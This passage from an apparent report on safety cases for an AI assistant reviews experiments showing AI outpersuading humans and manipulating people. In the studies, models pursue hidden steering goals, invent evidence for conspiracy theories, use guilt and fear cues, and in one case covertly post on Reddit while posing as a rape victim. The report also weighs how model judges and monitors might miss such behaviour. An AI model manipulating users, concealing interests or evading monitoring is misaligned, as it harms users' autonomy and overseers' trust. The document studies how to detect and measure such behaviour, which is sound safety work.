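*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or AI persuader, and rated it again. Conversations in the first two experiments typically lasted 14 minutes. The models included versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, all older than today's best models. The researchers paid the human persuaders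 well and offered all except the ordinary online workers prizes of up to £1,000. The AI's lead is how many more points it moved participants than the human persuaders did.

| Human persuaders | Their preparation | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | None | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | About 3 hours of live practice in the tournament | 5.6 |
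| 56 elite debaters, including 4 world champions | Chose the topics; about 8 hours of paid research | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours, with a tool that showed what the AI would have said | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the topics | 5.9 |

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI model or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. The canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence, compared with the average gift after a chat about something unrelated.

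The AI's advantage disappeared in one condition, where the researchers held its replies to roughly the debaters' length and speed. It normally wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. Under the limit, its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to +1.6), and the number of checkable factual claims it made in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of such claims closely predicted persuasiveness. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the AI won by supplying more information faster, although they cannot tell whether people weighed each claim or were simply impressed by the number.

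A developer can't support the inability argument just by making its assistant write short, slow replies, because the slowed AI was still as persuasive as coached championship debaters.

These experiments measured persuasion, not manipulation. The researchers told the models to argue with information, and giving someone 37 relevant facts may be a legitimate way to change their mind. But the claims did not have to be true to persuade. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and participants' sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what it said was inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). The example assistant's definition lists misrepresentation as one route to manipulation, and it evidently works on people who do not notice it. Akbulut and colleagues had already shown that Gemini 3 Pro could behave manipulatively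 when prompted to. A developer whose product runs on a model of this class cannot credibly argue that the product would fail to manipulate users if it tried.

It is less certain how much this matters outside the laboratory. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, accepts the experimental results but gives more weight to how little AI persuasion seems to have achieved in the world so far. Linch's best guess is that AI is more persuasive than the median person but less persuasive than the median professional, if persuasion includes things like building relationships and reaching mass audiences. Linch also objects that donations of less than a pound may reveal little about larger decisions. Some of Hackenburg and colleagues' findings support this caution. When they contacted participants again in September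 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect any effect on donations. They also note that it is hard to get 14 minutes of someone's attention without paying for it.

Some of this does not apply to the example assistant. Its users choose to talk to it and come back the next day, so an influence that fades could be renewed many times, although nobody has shown that repeated conversations have that effect. Many of the decisions it might influence are also small, such as staying online for another ten minutes or starting a free trial, and a £1 donation is a reasonable comparison for those. Laboratory tests may also understate what a system that uses deception can do. Linch compares two measurements of GPT-4o. OpenAI's contractors rated its arguments at about the 78th percentile of those by human users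 of a Reddit debating forum. When researchers in Zurich secretly let it post on the forum, it reached the 98th percentile, and in some posts it pretended to be a rape victim or a trauma counsellor.

Inability remains a good argument for weak or narrow systems. For example, a transport company's chatbot might only be able to choose among 200 answers about timetables, each of which an employee has read and approved. A reviewer could check every answer and the rule for choosing among them. A small model that writes freely about one subject is harder to assess, and its developer would have to test it on people. If the developer later replaced the small model with a leading one, the argument would no longer hold, even if the product looked the same to users.

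### What developers argue now

Google's public position on manipulation is still an inability argument, but it concerns much more serious harm than the example assistant's claim does. Google DeepMind (2025) added a capability threshold for harmful manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model that reaches none of the company's thresholds counts as safe enough to release because it should lack the capabilities needed to contribute substantially to severe harm. A model that reached the manipulation threshold would need a safety case before public release. Google warns that it may change this threshold substantially.

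The most detailed published result, in Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), concerns an older model. Gemini 3 Pro was better at manipulating people than a comparison without generative AI, but not significantly better than earlier models. It did not reach the alert threshold, which Google sets below the actual threshold as an early warning. This is compatible with Hackenburg and colleagues' results, because a model can out-argue a champion debater without being able to cause harm on a severe scale.

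The newest report, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), has a chapter on harmful manipulation that includes tests by independent testers. Its chapter on safeguards against misuse has headings for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological and similar weapons, but none for manipulation. That would make sense if Google still relies mainly on the argument that its models are incapable of harmful manipulation.

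Google's argument would not transfer well to the example assistant. Because the framework is about capabilities, Google concentrates on outcome harms, such as damage to the economy or democracy, and sets process harms aside. An assistant that made a million people feel slightly guilty about logging off might never come near the threshold. Google's framework also lets it consider, once a model reaches a threshold, whether other public models are similarly capable and have weaker protections. This is reasonable for misuse, since a propagandist turned away by one company can go to another. It does not excuse a company whose assistant manipulates its own customers, because the harm to them is the same whether or not a rival's assistant is also manipulative.

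xAI also tests for harmful manipulation, which xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) groups with weapons and cyberattacks as a dual-use capability, meaning one with both good and bad uses.

OpenAI, by contrast, removed persuasion in April 2025 from the categories it tracks under its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. The revised policy formally tracks only capabilities whose potential harm is severe, plausible, measurable, new, and either immediate or irreversible. OpenAI said it would instead handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse such as covert influence operations. Of these, only the rules for model behaviour directly address whether ChatGPT manipulates its users. The EU's code of practice still obliges OpenAI to assess harmful manipulation.

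The example assistant's developer cannot borrow any of these positions and has to build its argument from the other lines.

### The example assistant's claim tree

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, offer a useful pattern for a system that is too capable for an inability argument. Their hypothetical developer argues that the risk is below the limit now, that its tests give a cautious estimate of the risk a month ahead, and that it would correct any dangerous rise within that month. The example assistant's case borrows this division between the present and the future. It has four sub-claims:

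1. Manipulative cues are rare in representative use.
2. The assistant's influence on users does not exceed that of accurate, balanced information.
3. Training and business do not reward manipulation uncorrected.
4. Monitoring would catch a rise in manipulation and trigger action.

Claims 1 and 2 support the top claim for the assistant as it is today, and claims 3 and 4 are meant to support it for the rest of the six months. Each step depends on an assumption that the developer could easily leave unstated.

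Claim 1 is a modest form of the trustworthiness argument. It concerns how often the assistant uses tactics such as false urgency or appeals to guilt, not what the model's goals are. It supports the top claim only if these cues are a good stand-in for manipulation, and they are an imperfect one. The mattress advice with a hidden sponsor might contain no recognisable tactic, while "this discount ends tonight" looks like a cue even when it is true and useful. The developer therefore has to measure how often its list of cues misses conversations that meet the definition of manipulation, and add those to the total. The argument also depends on the sampled conversations resembling real ones, including those with frightened or lonely users, and on the assistant behaving no better when it can tell that someone is testing it.

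Claim 2 is a limited claim about the assistant's power over people. Suppose one group of users discusses the paid plan with the assistant, while a similar group reads an accurate, balanced page about its costs and benefits. If 12% of the first group upgrade and 8% of the second, something other than the information on the page persuaded the extra 4 in 100. The assumption is that manipulation produces this kind of excess. However, Hackenburg and colleagues found that their AI persuaded people better when it made more claims. The assistant might therefore have sold more upgrades because it answered more questions, so the page has to include the same information the assistant gives. Even equal upgrade rates would not rule out manipulation, because it could push some users towards the paid plan and others away from it, leaving the average unchanged.

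The two claims also differ greatly in precision. If the assistant manipulated users in 1 of every 5,000 conversations, twice the permitted rate, an experiment with 5,000 people would include about one manipulated person, too few to detect. Claim 1 therefore has to support the figure of 1 in 10,000 almost alone. Claim 2 is meant to cover widespread influence that the people who wrote the list of cues did not think of. Using both claims assumes that no important kind of manipulation is both too subtle for the list and too rare for the experiment. Neither claim supports that assumption, but the separate limits for minors and people in crisis help narrow the gap by directing extra testing to the users most at risk.

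Claim 3 is the incentives argument. Given how the developer earns its money, it can't honestly claim that nothing rewards manipulation. It can only claim that it has found the rewards and counteracts them, for instance by not using the length of conversations as a training signal. This argument assumes that manipulation comes mainly from what the developer rewards. A model may also have learned to flatter or induce guilt from the human writing in its training data, and Claim 3 would not rule that out. It does give a reason to expect that an assistant's rate of manipulation, if low today, will not rise as the company adjusts the assistant to improve sales.

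Claim 4 is the safeguards argument, which depends critically on how quickly the developer responds. Clymer and colleagues chose a month as an arbitrary example of the time a developer might need, but that could be far too long for this product. Suppose the assistant normally manipulates users in 1 of every 20,000 conversations, or 500 a day. Over six months, that would use up half of its allowance of about 182,000. If a faulty update raised the rate to 1 in 1,000, or 10,000 conversations a day, the assistant would use up the other half in less than ten days. The developer would have to notice the problem, find the cause and fix it within that time.

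This argument also assumes that someone at the company has the authority to withdraw a profitable update and is willing to use it. Monitoring for manipulation is a safeguard only if the developer has decided beforehand how it will respond when manipulation and subscriptions rise together. The case should therefore state the level of manipulation that triggers a withdrawal and name the person responsible for ordering it.

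The four claims may also fail together, which affects how much overall confidence the developer can state. The developer might use the same model judge (a language model that labels conversations) both to count cues for claim 1 and to detect a rise in them under claim 4. If that judge misses politely worded appeals to guilt, the assistant would look honest at first, and the developer would not notice if those appeals later became more common. Having people read a separate sample of conversations would reveal the fault, as long as they don't see the judge's labels first.

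## Measuring effects on people in controlled experiments

The second claim in the example assistant's case is that it influences users no more than accurate, balanced information would. The developer cannot check this from transcripts, because the same sentence may change one reader's mind but not another's. The developer has to measure the assistant's efficacy, meaning how much contact with it changes what people believe or do compared with a control group. Several large experiments have measured this for other AI systems. In most of them, the researchers told the model which way to push people, so the results are better evidence of what a model can do than of what an ordinary assistant does.

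### How the experiment works

Suppose the developer wants to know whether the assistant talks people into the paid plan. An experiment would have six steps:

1. Recruit adults who resemble the assistant's users, and publish the analysis plan before anyone takes part.
2. Ask each person, on a scale from 0 to 100, how sure they are that the paid plan is worth its price.
3. Assign each person at random either to discuss the plan with the assistant or to a control group.
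4. Ask the same question again.
5. Offer a choice that costs something, such as giving up part of a £3 payment for a month of the plan.
6. Debrief everyone by explaining what the study tested and correcting anything false that they heard.

Random assignment lets the developer attribute a difference between the groups to the assistant. Customers who choose to ask about the paid plan are already more interested in it than those who don't, so comparing them with other customers would provide little evidence of the assistant's effect.

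An experiment can include a choice that requires participants to give something up, because people's beliefs can change without a matching change in what they do. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued for or against it. In the last of their four experiments, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4 each raised belief by more than 20 points when they argued for the theory. The share of people who said they would post in its favour rose by less than 9 points, which was not statistically significant.

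Debriefing has to undo the study's effects on participants, and a general notice may not be enough to do this. Costello and colleagues gave everyone whom the model had misled a second conversation, in which another model rebutted each false claim. In their first experiment, this lowered belief in the theory by 19 points and left people about 6 points more sceptical than they were at the start. Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* describes experiments with more than 2,500 people in which biased writing suggestions changed opinions on subjects such as the death penalty. Neither a warning beforehand nor a debriefing afterwards prevented the change.

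### What to compare the assistant with

The choice of control group decides what the developer can conclude:

| Control group | What a difference would show | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| No contact, or a chat about something else | The assistant's whole effect, including the effect of good reasons | Whether plain information would have done the same |
| A page of text | What a conversation adds to reading | Whether the addition came from better answers, more facts or pressure |
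| The same assistant arguing the other side | How far the assistant can steer people | What people would have chosen without any steering |
| A balanced assistant with the same facts | The effect of how the assistant presents those facts | Whether the balanced assistant is really balanced |

A balanced assistant suits the example claim best. The developer could give a second copy of the model a fact sheet about the plan, tell it to set out both sides and help the user decide, and have outsiders check its answers for slant. The facts have to match because they do much of the persuading. An earlier study by Hackenburg and colleagues, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, which *Science* published in 2025, found that the main influence on persuasiveness was how much factual information a model's replies contained. Neither the size of the model nor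 tailoring the message to the reader mattered as much. (The later contest between AI and debaters pointed the same way.)

The evidence on tailoring messages to the reader is mixed. Hackenburg's team found small effects, while a 2024 study by Sandra Matz and colleagues found that messages fitted to a reader's psychological profile persuaded significantly better than general ones. Akbulut and colleagues, who contrast the two, suggest that the teams may have meant different things by personalisation. Because the example assistant remembers its users, the developer should test it with its memory switched on and filled with realistic past conversations.

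If the comparison group uses a balanced assistant built from the same model as the assistant being tested, the experiment can't detect flattery that the model gives everyone, because both groups will receive it. Adding a third group that reads a page of text covering the same facts would reveal the flattery's effect.

### Google DeepMind's nine studies

The largest experiments on manipulation itself are the nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro that Akbulut and colleagues ran at Google DeepMind, with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. People in the policy studies considered a proposal, such as letting the police use live facial recognition, and could then sign a petition and donate part of their payment. In the finance studies, they divided an imaginary sum between a steady fund and a risky one, then chose whether to stake a bonus on that split. In the health studies, they compared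 two food supplements and could spend some of their bonus on a trial supply. The researchers invented the charities, funds and supplements.

About a third of the participants read six cards that favoured one side. The others exchanged at least five messages with the model, which had the hidden goal of winning them over to one option. Under "explicit steering", the model was instructed to use particular manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear. Under "non-explicit steering", it received only the goal and an instruction not to deceive anyone or invent information.

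The table gives the odds ratio for each outcome, comparing the model with the cards, with the 95% confidence interval in brackets. A value of 1 means the odds of the outcome were the same for both.

| Outcome | Subject | Explicit steering | Non-explicit steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held an existing view more strongly | Public policy | 1.46 (1.17–1.81) | 1.39 (1.12–1.73) |
| | Finance | 4.76 (3.65–6.21) | 3.53 (2.71–4.61) |
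| | Health | 1.04 (0.82–1.32) | 0.73 (0.58–0.93) |
| Changed sides | Public policy | 2.10 (1.64–2.69) | 1.83 (1.43–2.35) |
| | Finance | 3.44 (2.63–4.51) | 3.05 (2.33–3.98) |
| | Health | 1.42 (1.11–1.82) | 0.79 (0.62–1.02) |
| Signed a petition or asked to see an adviser | Public policy | 1.34 (1.13–1.58) | 1.25 (1.06–1.48) |
| | Finance | 1.20 (0.96–1.49) | 1.16 (0.93–1.45) |
| | Health | 1.07 (0.87–1.32) | 1.05 (0.85–1.29) |
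| Committed money | Public policy | 1.25 (0.99–1.58) | 1.25 (0.98–1.58) |
| | Finance | 1.52 (1.28–1.81) | 1.38 (1.16–1.63) |
| | Health | 1.16 (0.87–1.53) | 1.02 (0.77–1.36) |

Odds ratios look larger than the changes they describe. In the finance studies, 314 of the 504 people who could change sides (62%) did so after talking to the model under non-explicit steering, compared with 153 of 435 (35%) after reading the cards. The odds of switching were 314 to 190 with the model and 153 to 282 with the cards, which gives a ratio of 3.05, although the share who switched less than doubled. The share who staked money rose less, from 52% to 60%.

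The results varied greatly by subject. On investments, the model was far more persuasive than the cards, and on policy it was somewhat more persuasive. On supplements, the model under non-explicit steering was worse than the cards at strengthening people's views. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that safety training made the model stiff and repetitive on health, and participants did rate it as more repetitive there. But the health cards, which were made to look like reviews from a focus group, were also unusually persuasive. An odds ratio depends as much on the control as on the AI, so a developer could make almost any assistant look harmless by comparing it with a sufficiently persuasive control.

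Using more manipulative cues did not reliably make the model more effective. In the policy studies, 30.3% of its replies contained at least one cue under explicit steering and 8.8% under non-explicit steering, according to a model judge (the next section covers such judges' errors). Yet the two kinds of steering had about the same effect on every policy outcome. Within conversations, appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less change in the intended direction, while maligning other groups of people and raising doubts about sources such as the news were correlated with more. But these correlations may not show what the cues themselves did. For example, the model may have turned to guilt with people who were already resisting it, which could make guilt look ineffective even if it worked on some of them.

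In a safety case, evidence about manipulative cues cannot replace evidence about effects, because an assistant that rarely uses recognisable tactics may still influence people a good deal. An assistant that keeps trying to make people feel guilty may also wrong them without changing what they do.

Outcomes differed between at least two countries for every measure and subject, and Indian participants usually differed from British and American ones. They were more willing to sign up or pay in the policy and health studies, although their existing views strengthened less. However, the researchers pooled the conditions for these tests, so the results show that people in different countries responded differently to the tasks, but not whether the model's advantage over the cards differed. The example assistant's developer should calculate the difference between the assistant and its control separately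 for each country.

None of the nine studies measured ordinary use. Even the milder instructions gave the model a side to argue for and told it to hide that goal, while the example assistant's developer gives it no such instructions. The closest test was a set of simulated conversations in which one model played the participant and the other was told simply to help that participant decide. The judge found cues in 1.9% of those replies, compared with 22.3% and 64.5% in simulations of the two steered conditions. The 1.9% figure is not an estimate for a real product, because the users were simulated and the judge found far more cues in the steered simulations than in the real conversations. To support its claim about ordinary use, the developer would have to run the experiment with the instructions its customers' assistant receives.

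### Influence that people do not report

An experiment on experts suggests that users' own reports of whether an assistant influenced them would be poor evidence, although they would be much cheaper to collect than experimental data. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Anthropic, October 2026), Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 specialists in causal analysis to judge whether a fictional farming cooperative should expand or end an advisory programme. Each specialist worked for about an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

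The analysis required four decisions on which reasonable experts could differ. One was whether to measure the harvest per hectare or per dollar spent (Turner, *AI advice and expert judgment*, 2026). A coin flip determined which option the agent would favour for each decision, and the participants did not know this. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) adds that the agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly, never falsify data and change its position if the data clearly pointed the other way.

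Participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's arguments when justifying their choices, some almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. The study is small, and the researchers registered their analysis plan after the first 17 people had begun, but the gap between 86% and 50% is too large for either fact to explain.

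It is debatable whether the agent manipulated anyone. Its arguments were honest and both options were defensible, so a reviewer reading the transcripts might find nothing wrong. But the agent concealed a preference unrelated to the participant's problem, and the safety case counts concealing an interest as one route to manipulation. The experiment also did not separate people who found the arguments convincing from those who went along to save effort. Whether or not this was manipulation, a developer's user survey could miss such influence, because very few of these experts mentioned the agent when explaining their choices, and they were better placed than most customers to notice its effect.

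*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found a similar problem when the influence was plainly harmful. Its 233 participants considered everyday problems, such as choosing a fitness tracker or handling a quarrel with a friend. For each problem, they rated four options, one of which was designed to be the best, before and after consulting an AI adviser. One adviser was neutral and tried to help. Two others secretly aimed to steer participants toward one of the worse options, and one of these also had a list of manipulative tactics.

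In the emotional scenarios, people moved to a worse option in 42.3% of cases with the adviser that had only a hidden goal, 41.5% with the one that also had the tactics, and 12.8% with the neutral one. In the financial scenarios, the rate was about 60% with both manipulative advisers. The paper gives the neutral adviser's rate as 28.3% in one place and 35.8% in another, both far below 60%. People evidently make some poor choices even after honest advice, so a control group is needed to measure how many.

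The version that *PNAS* published in September 2026 confirmed that adding manipulative tactics did not reliably increase the effect. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) explains that the hidden goal was a score that gave 100 points for the target, 50 for another bad option and none for the best one. A company that rewarded its assistant for sales would give it a similar goal, perhaps unintentionally.

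In the financial scenarios, 97.5% of participants called the neutral adviser helpful, compared with 86.8% for the adviser with only a hidden goal and 78.9% for the one with tactics. The ratings therefore contained some information, but a developer that surveyed only its own users would probably take 87% satisfaction as good news. Some participants suspected the manipulative advisers without being asked about it, including 28.9% of those who received financial advice from the one with tactics. Open questions about an adviser's motives may therefore be more informative than satisfaction scores, although most participants raised no suspicion.

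Akbulut and colleagues' finance studies produced the same kind of false reassurance. Participants rated how much they agreed that the chatbot's main priority was helping them make the best decision for themselves. The average was 3.8 out of 5, even when the model was instructed to manipulate them.

### What an accuracy instruction changes

Because much of an AI system's persuasive effect comes from factual claims, a developer might try to prevent manipulation by telling its assistant to say only true things. Costello and colleagues tested this approach with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. In two experiments, they allowed the model to invent evidence when arguing for a conspiracy theory. On a scale from 0 to 100, belief in the theory rose by 13.6 points with a version whose safeguards had been removed and by 11.9 points with the standard version. In a third experiment, they told the standard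 model to use only accurate and truthful arguments, and belief rose by only 4.6 points. With the same instruction, the model remained about as persuasive when it argued against conspiracy theories.

Part of the improvement came from conversations in which the model failed to argue for the theory. This happened in about 15% of conversations under the new instruction, often because the model began listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. People in those conversations became 14 points more sceptical. When the model did argue for the theory, its persuasive effect was 64% as large as that of the standard version without the instruction.

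False claims fell from 22.8% of the relevant claims to 5.9%, but some of the influence remained. A model can mislead with true statements by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out context, a practice known as paltering. When the standard model was free to lie, the most accurate quarter of its conversations raised belief by 11.5 points, about as much as the average conversation.

An accuracy instruction is therefore a sensible precaution but limited evidence. The developer could cite it in the safety case as a reason to expect less manipulation, along with an experiment showing how much influence remains. The developer should label that support as tentative, because Costello and colleagues filed no separate plan for their third experiment and treat it as exploratory.

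### How many people the experiment needs

Small studies often miss real effects, so finding no statistically significant difference does not show that the assistant has no effect, although people commonly draw that conclusion. In Anthropic's trial, the agent's preference appeared to shift the experts' final recommendation by roughly 20 percentage points, but with only 50 participants, the result was not statistically significant.

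Calling a result "insignificant" can mislead, because two insignificant results can rule out effects of different sizes. In Akbulut and colleagues' policy studies, 14.6% of people donated money under non-explicit steering, compared with 12.1% of those who read the cards. In their health studies, 9.9% paid for a supplement trial, compared with 9.7%. Neither difference was significant, but one-sided 95% upper limits calculated from the raw counts allow a true rise of up to 4.8 percentage points in the policy studies and 2.3 in the health studies. A developer that had promised to rule out a rise of 3 points would have succeeded in the health studies but not in the policy studies.

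Medical researchers face the same difficulty when they want to show that a new drug is no worse than an old one. They use a non-inferiority test, in which they first fix a margin, the largest difference they will tolerate, and claim success only if the upper limit of the confidence interval falls below it. Costello and colleagues do something similar when they find no effect, by reporting how large a difference would still be consistent with their data.

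Suppose that 30% of people who talk to the balanced assistant start a free trial of the paid plan, and the developer wants to rule out a rise of 5 percentage points. It accepts a 5% chance of passing an assistant that really does cause a 5-point rise. It also wants an 80% chance of passing an assistant that causes no rise. The number of people needed in each group is approximately

*n* = 2 × *p*(1 − *p*) × (1.645 + 0.842)² / *d*²

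where *p* is the base rate and *d* is the margin, both written as fractions. The number 1.645 comes from the 5% risk and 0.842 from the 80% chance. With *p* = 0.30 and *d* = 0.05, each group needs about 1,040 people.

If 312 of the 1,040 people in the control group (30%) start a trial and 320 people in the assistant's group do so, the rise is 0.8 percentage points with an upper limit of 4.1, and the assistant passes. If 343 people in the assistant's group do so instead, the rise is 3.0 points with an upper limit of 6.3. That difference is not statistically significant in an ordinary test (p = 0.14), but the assistant fails because the data have not ruled out a 5-point rise.

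Narrower margins require much larger groups, because the formula divides by the square of the margin. Ruling out a 1-point rise takes about 26,000 people per group. Ruling out a rise of one person in 10,000, the rate in the example assistant's top claim, would take about 260 million per group, so support for that figure has to come from reading conversations.

The margin also reflects a judgement about what the developer may do to people. If the assistant discussed the paid plan with 100,000 users a day, a 5-point margin would allow it to talk 5,000 of them into free trials they would not otherwise have started. The developer has to choose the margin before it sees any data and explain the choice in the case. It also has to narrow the claim to say that the assistant's influence exceeds that of balanced information by no more than 5 points on the outcomes tested.

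Testing several subjects and countries adds to the cost. If the developer copied Google DeepMind's plan of three subjects in three countries and designed each of the nine tests so that a harmless assistant had an 80% chance of passing, the assistant would pass all nine only about 13% of the time. Raising that to 80% would take about 2,200 people in each group, or nearly 40,000 in total. The developer would be tempted to report only the tests that went well, which is another reason to publish the plan first.

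### Defeaters and replies

A reviewer could accept all of this arithmetic and still doubt that the experiment says much about the example assistant's users.

The sessions may be too short. Half of the conversations in Costello and colleagues' study lasted less than ten minutes, while the example assistant may talk to someone every day for months. The developer can address this by giving volunteers either the normal assistant or the balanced one for a month and measuring their beliefs and spending at the end. It would have to follow up with volunteers who stopped using the assistant, because those who were annoyed or upset by it are the most likely to leave. The top claim covers six months, so the case also needs evidence from live use (see the section on monitoring). If the developer runs only single sessions, it should state that in the claim.

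Paid volunteers may also differ from real users. They take part for the money, and some rush, while others read unusually carefully because they suspect a test. It is hard to predict how this biases the result. Costello and colleagues found that people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade and people who used it often were harder to persuade, and the example assistant's regular customers probably fit both descriptions. The developer should recruit from its own customers and report separate results for those who trust the assistant most. This will still miss customers who never answer invitations, some of whom may be the most isolated.

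Ethical limits on harm are less of an obstacle for the developer than for academic researchers. Sabour and colleagues had to use imaginary problems because their advisers were trying to mislead people. The developer is testing a product that its customers already use and that has not been told to manipulate them, so it can use real decisions with small stakes. But a £3 purchase reveals little about whether someone would leave a partner or stop taking medicine on the assistant's advice. The developer could vary the stakes, for example by offering choices worth £1, £10 and £50, and see whether the assistant's extra influence shrinks as the amounts grow. If it does, that would be some reason to expect less influence over larger purchases, but much weaker evidence about relationships and health, which the experiment would not have measured.

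The lack of vulnerable participants is harder to address. Sabour and colleagues rightly screened out people whose physical or mental health put them at risk of distress. Even among those who remained, people with lower self-esteem were more likely to switch to a worse financial choice. An experiment on healthy adults may therefore understate the effect on the users most at risk.

The developer could avoid part of this problem by testing a gentler product. It would randomly assign users with signs of financial or emotional distress to either the normal assistant or a version without upgrade offers and reminders to come back. Nobody would be worse off, and an ethics board is more likely to approve this than an attempt to pressure such users. If the group with the gentler version bought far fewer subscriptions and did not miss them, the developer would have learned that the normal version was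 leading similar users to buy subscriptions they could happily do without. However, such users are scarce. With 500 in each group and a 30% base rate, the experiment could rule out only differences of about 7 percentage points or more, which is not precise enough for the stricter limit that the safety case sets for people in crisis.

Published results also become outdated quickly. Akbulut and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, and Google has since released Gemini 4. Results differ between leading models, too. When Costello and colleagues gave the same instructions to four models, Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief in conspiracy theories by 23 points and Gemini 3 Pro by 16. GPT-5.2 lowered it by 14, because it usually ignored the instructions and argued against the theory. A developer therefore cannot use the GPT-5.2 result as evidence in a safety case for a product that runs on a different model.

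The remedy is to repeat the experiment whenever the model changes. Akbulut and colleagues have published their materials, which makes this easier, but recruiting 2,080 people and analysing their answers could still take weeks. If the developer updates the assistant every month and finishes each experiment six weeks after the update, the results will always describe a version it has already replaced. To avoid this, it would have to release each new version only after that version had passed the test.

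## Measuring how often the system tries to manipulate

No affordable experiment on people could support the figure of 1 in 10,000 in the example assistant's top claim, so the developer has to count manipulative conversations directly, using a behaviour test. The test measures the assistant's propensity, meaning how often it uses manipulative cues under given conditions. It runs the assistant through tens of thousands of conversations, and a model judge labels each one. If manipulation is that rare, most of the conversations that even a good judge flags will not be manipulative.

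### Building the test

The developer starts with a list of cues, each with a definition and examples. Akbulut and colleagues chose eight with the help of outside experts: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, false promises, false urgency, pressure to conform, maligning other groups, raising doubts about the people and institutions around the user, and raising doubts about the user's own perception. That list would cover the use of guilt in the reminder to take a tablet, but not the flattery about the business plan or the hidden sponsorship by the mattress company. In *CogManip*, Yue, Yan and colleagues (2026) use a list of 15 tactics, including two kinds of sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), obfuscation and encouraging dependency. The example assistant's developer could combine the two lists and add the concealment of a commercial interest.

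After the judge spots a cue, it must check whether the message meets the safety case's two-part definition of manipulation. Otherwise, it would count every truthful "this discount ends tonight" as manipulation.

Most of the scenarios should come from a random sample of real conversations, with personal details removed, so that the mix of subjects matches the product's actual use. The developer also needs a separate set of high-risk scenarios, such as those involving teenagers, people in debt and customers trying to cancel, because a random sample contains too few of them. If 1% of conversations are with people in acute distress, a sample of 30,000 includes about 300 of them, and finding no manipulation in 300 conversations shows only that the rate is below 1 in 100. The developer should report the high-risk results separately, because mixing them into the main sample would distort the overall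 rate.

A second model usually plays the user. In Akbulut and colleagues' simulations, this model played one of four characters, who knew a lot or a little about the subject and tended to accept or resist the assistant's suggestions. Yue and colleagues gave each simulated user a personality and some psychological weaknesses, then ran each conversation for four turns. Emotional blackmail and encouraging dependency appeared mainly in the later turns, so a one-question test would have missed much of both. Four turns is still short for a product that remembers its users, so the developer should fill the assistant's memory with past chats and continue some of the conversations over several simulated weeks.

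The main test has to use the instructions the assistant receives in the real product. Anthropic's September 2026 system card (a developer's published account of a model's tests) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the safety instructions on claude.ai improved the model's results. A second run should use adversarial instructions, such as an order to keep users talking. These results do not count towards the 1 in 10,000, but they show what might happen if someone in sales later wrote a careless instruction.

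Models respond differently to such instructions. When Yue and colleagues told DeepSeek-V3.2 to pursue goals such as steering users towards one option or making them more dependent, its average score for encouraging dependency rose by 0.70 on a ten-point scale. The score fell by 1.41 when they told it to be objective and respect the user's autonomy. With GPT-5.4, neither instruction made much difference to how well the simulated users resisted.

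### What the benchmarks have found

Several research groups have published tests of this kind that anyone can run on a new model. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), an early example, uses prompts written to provoke six kinds of "dark pattern", a term from web design for a trick that pushes people into something they did not intend to do. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) compares models on six tasks, including one in which the model sells a product to a scripted buyer who asks five factual questions about it.

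| | Kran and colleagues | Yue and colleagues | Zaman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 660 prompts, 14 models | 1,000 scenarios, 13 models | 13,590 runs, 6 models |
| Length | One reply | Four turns | Depends on the task |
| Scoring | Three model judges | One model judge, which scores 15 tactics from 0 to 10 | Fixed rules, with no model judge |
| Main result | Dark patterns in 48% of conversations, from 30% to 61% by model | Four models average above 30 out of 150 | A model's rank on one task hardly predicts its rank on another |

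None of these figures estimates how often people encounter manipulation in ordinary use. Kran and colleagues' 48% comes from prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour in models that are now well out of date. One of their six categories is harmful content, such as a story that someone could use as misinformation. Such content need not manipulate the user, but excluding the category only lowers the average to 47%. Yue and colleagues gave the assistant an objective hidden from the user. Their judge also read the model's private reasoning, so a high score may partly reflect plans that never reached the user.

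The benchmarks are more useful for comparing models and for showing what a test should vary. In Yue and colleagues' test, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored highest for manipulation, and all four were among the most capable models tested. GPT-5.4 was about as capable but scored lower, which suggests that training can keep a capable model from manipulating people.

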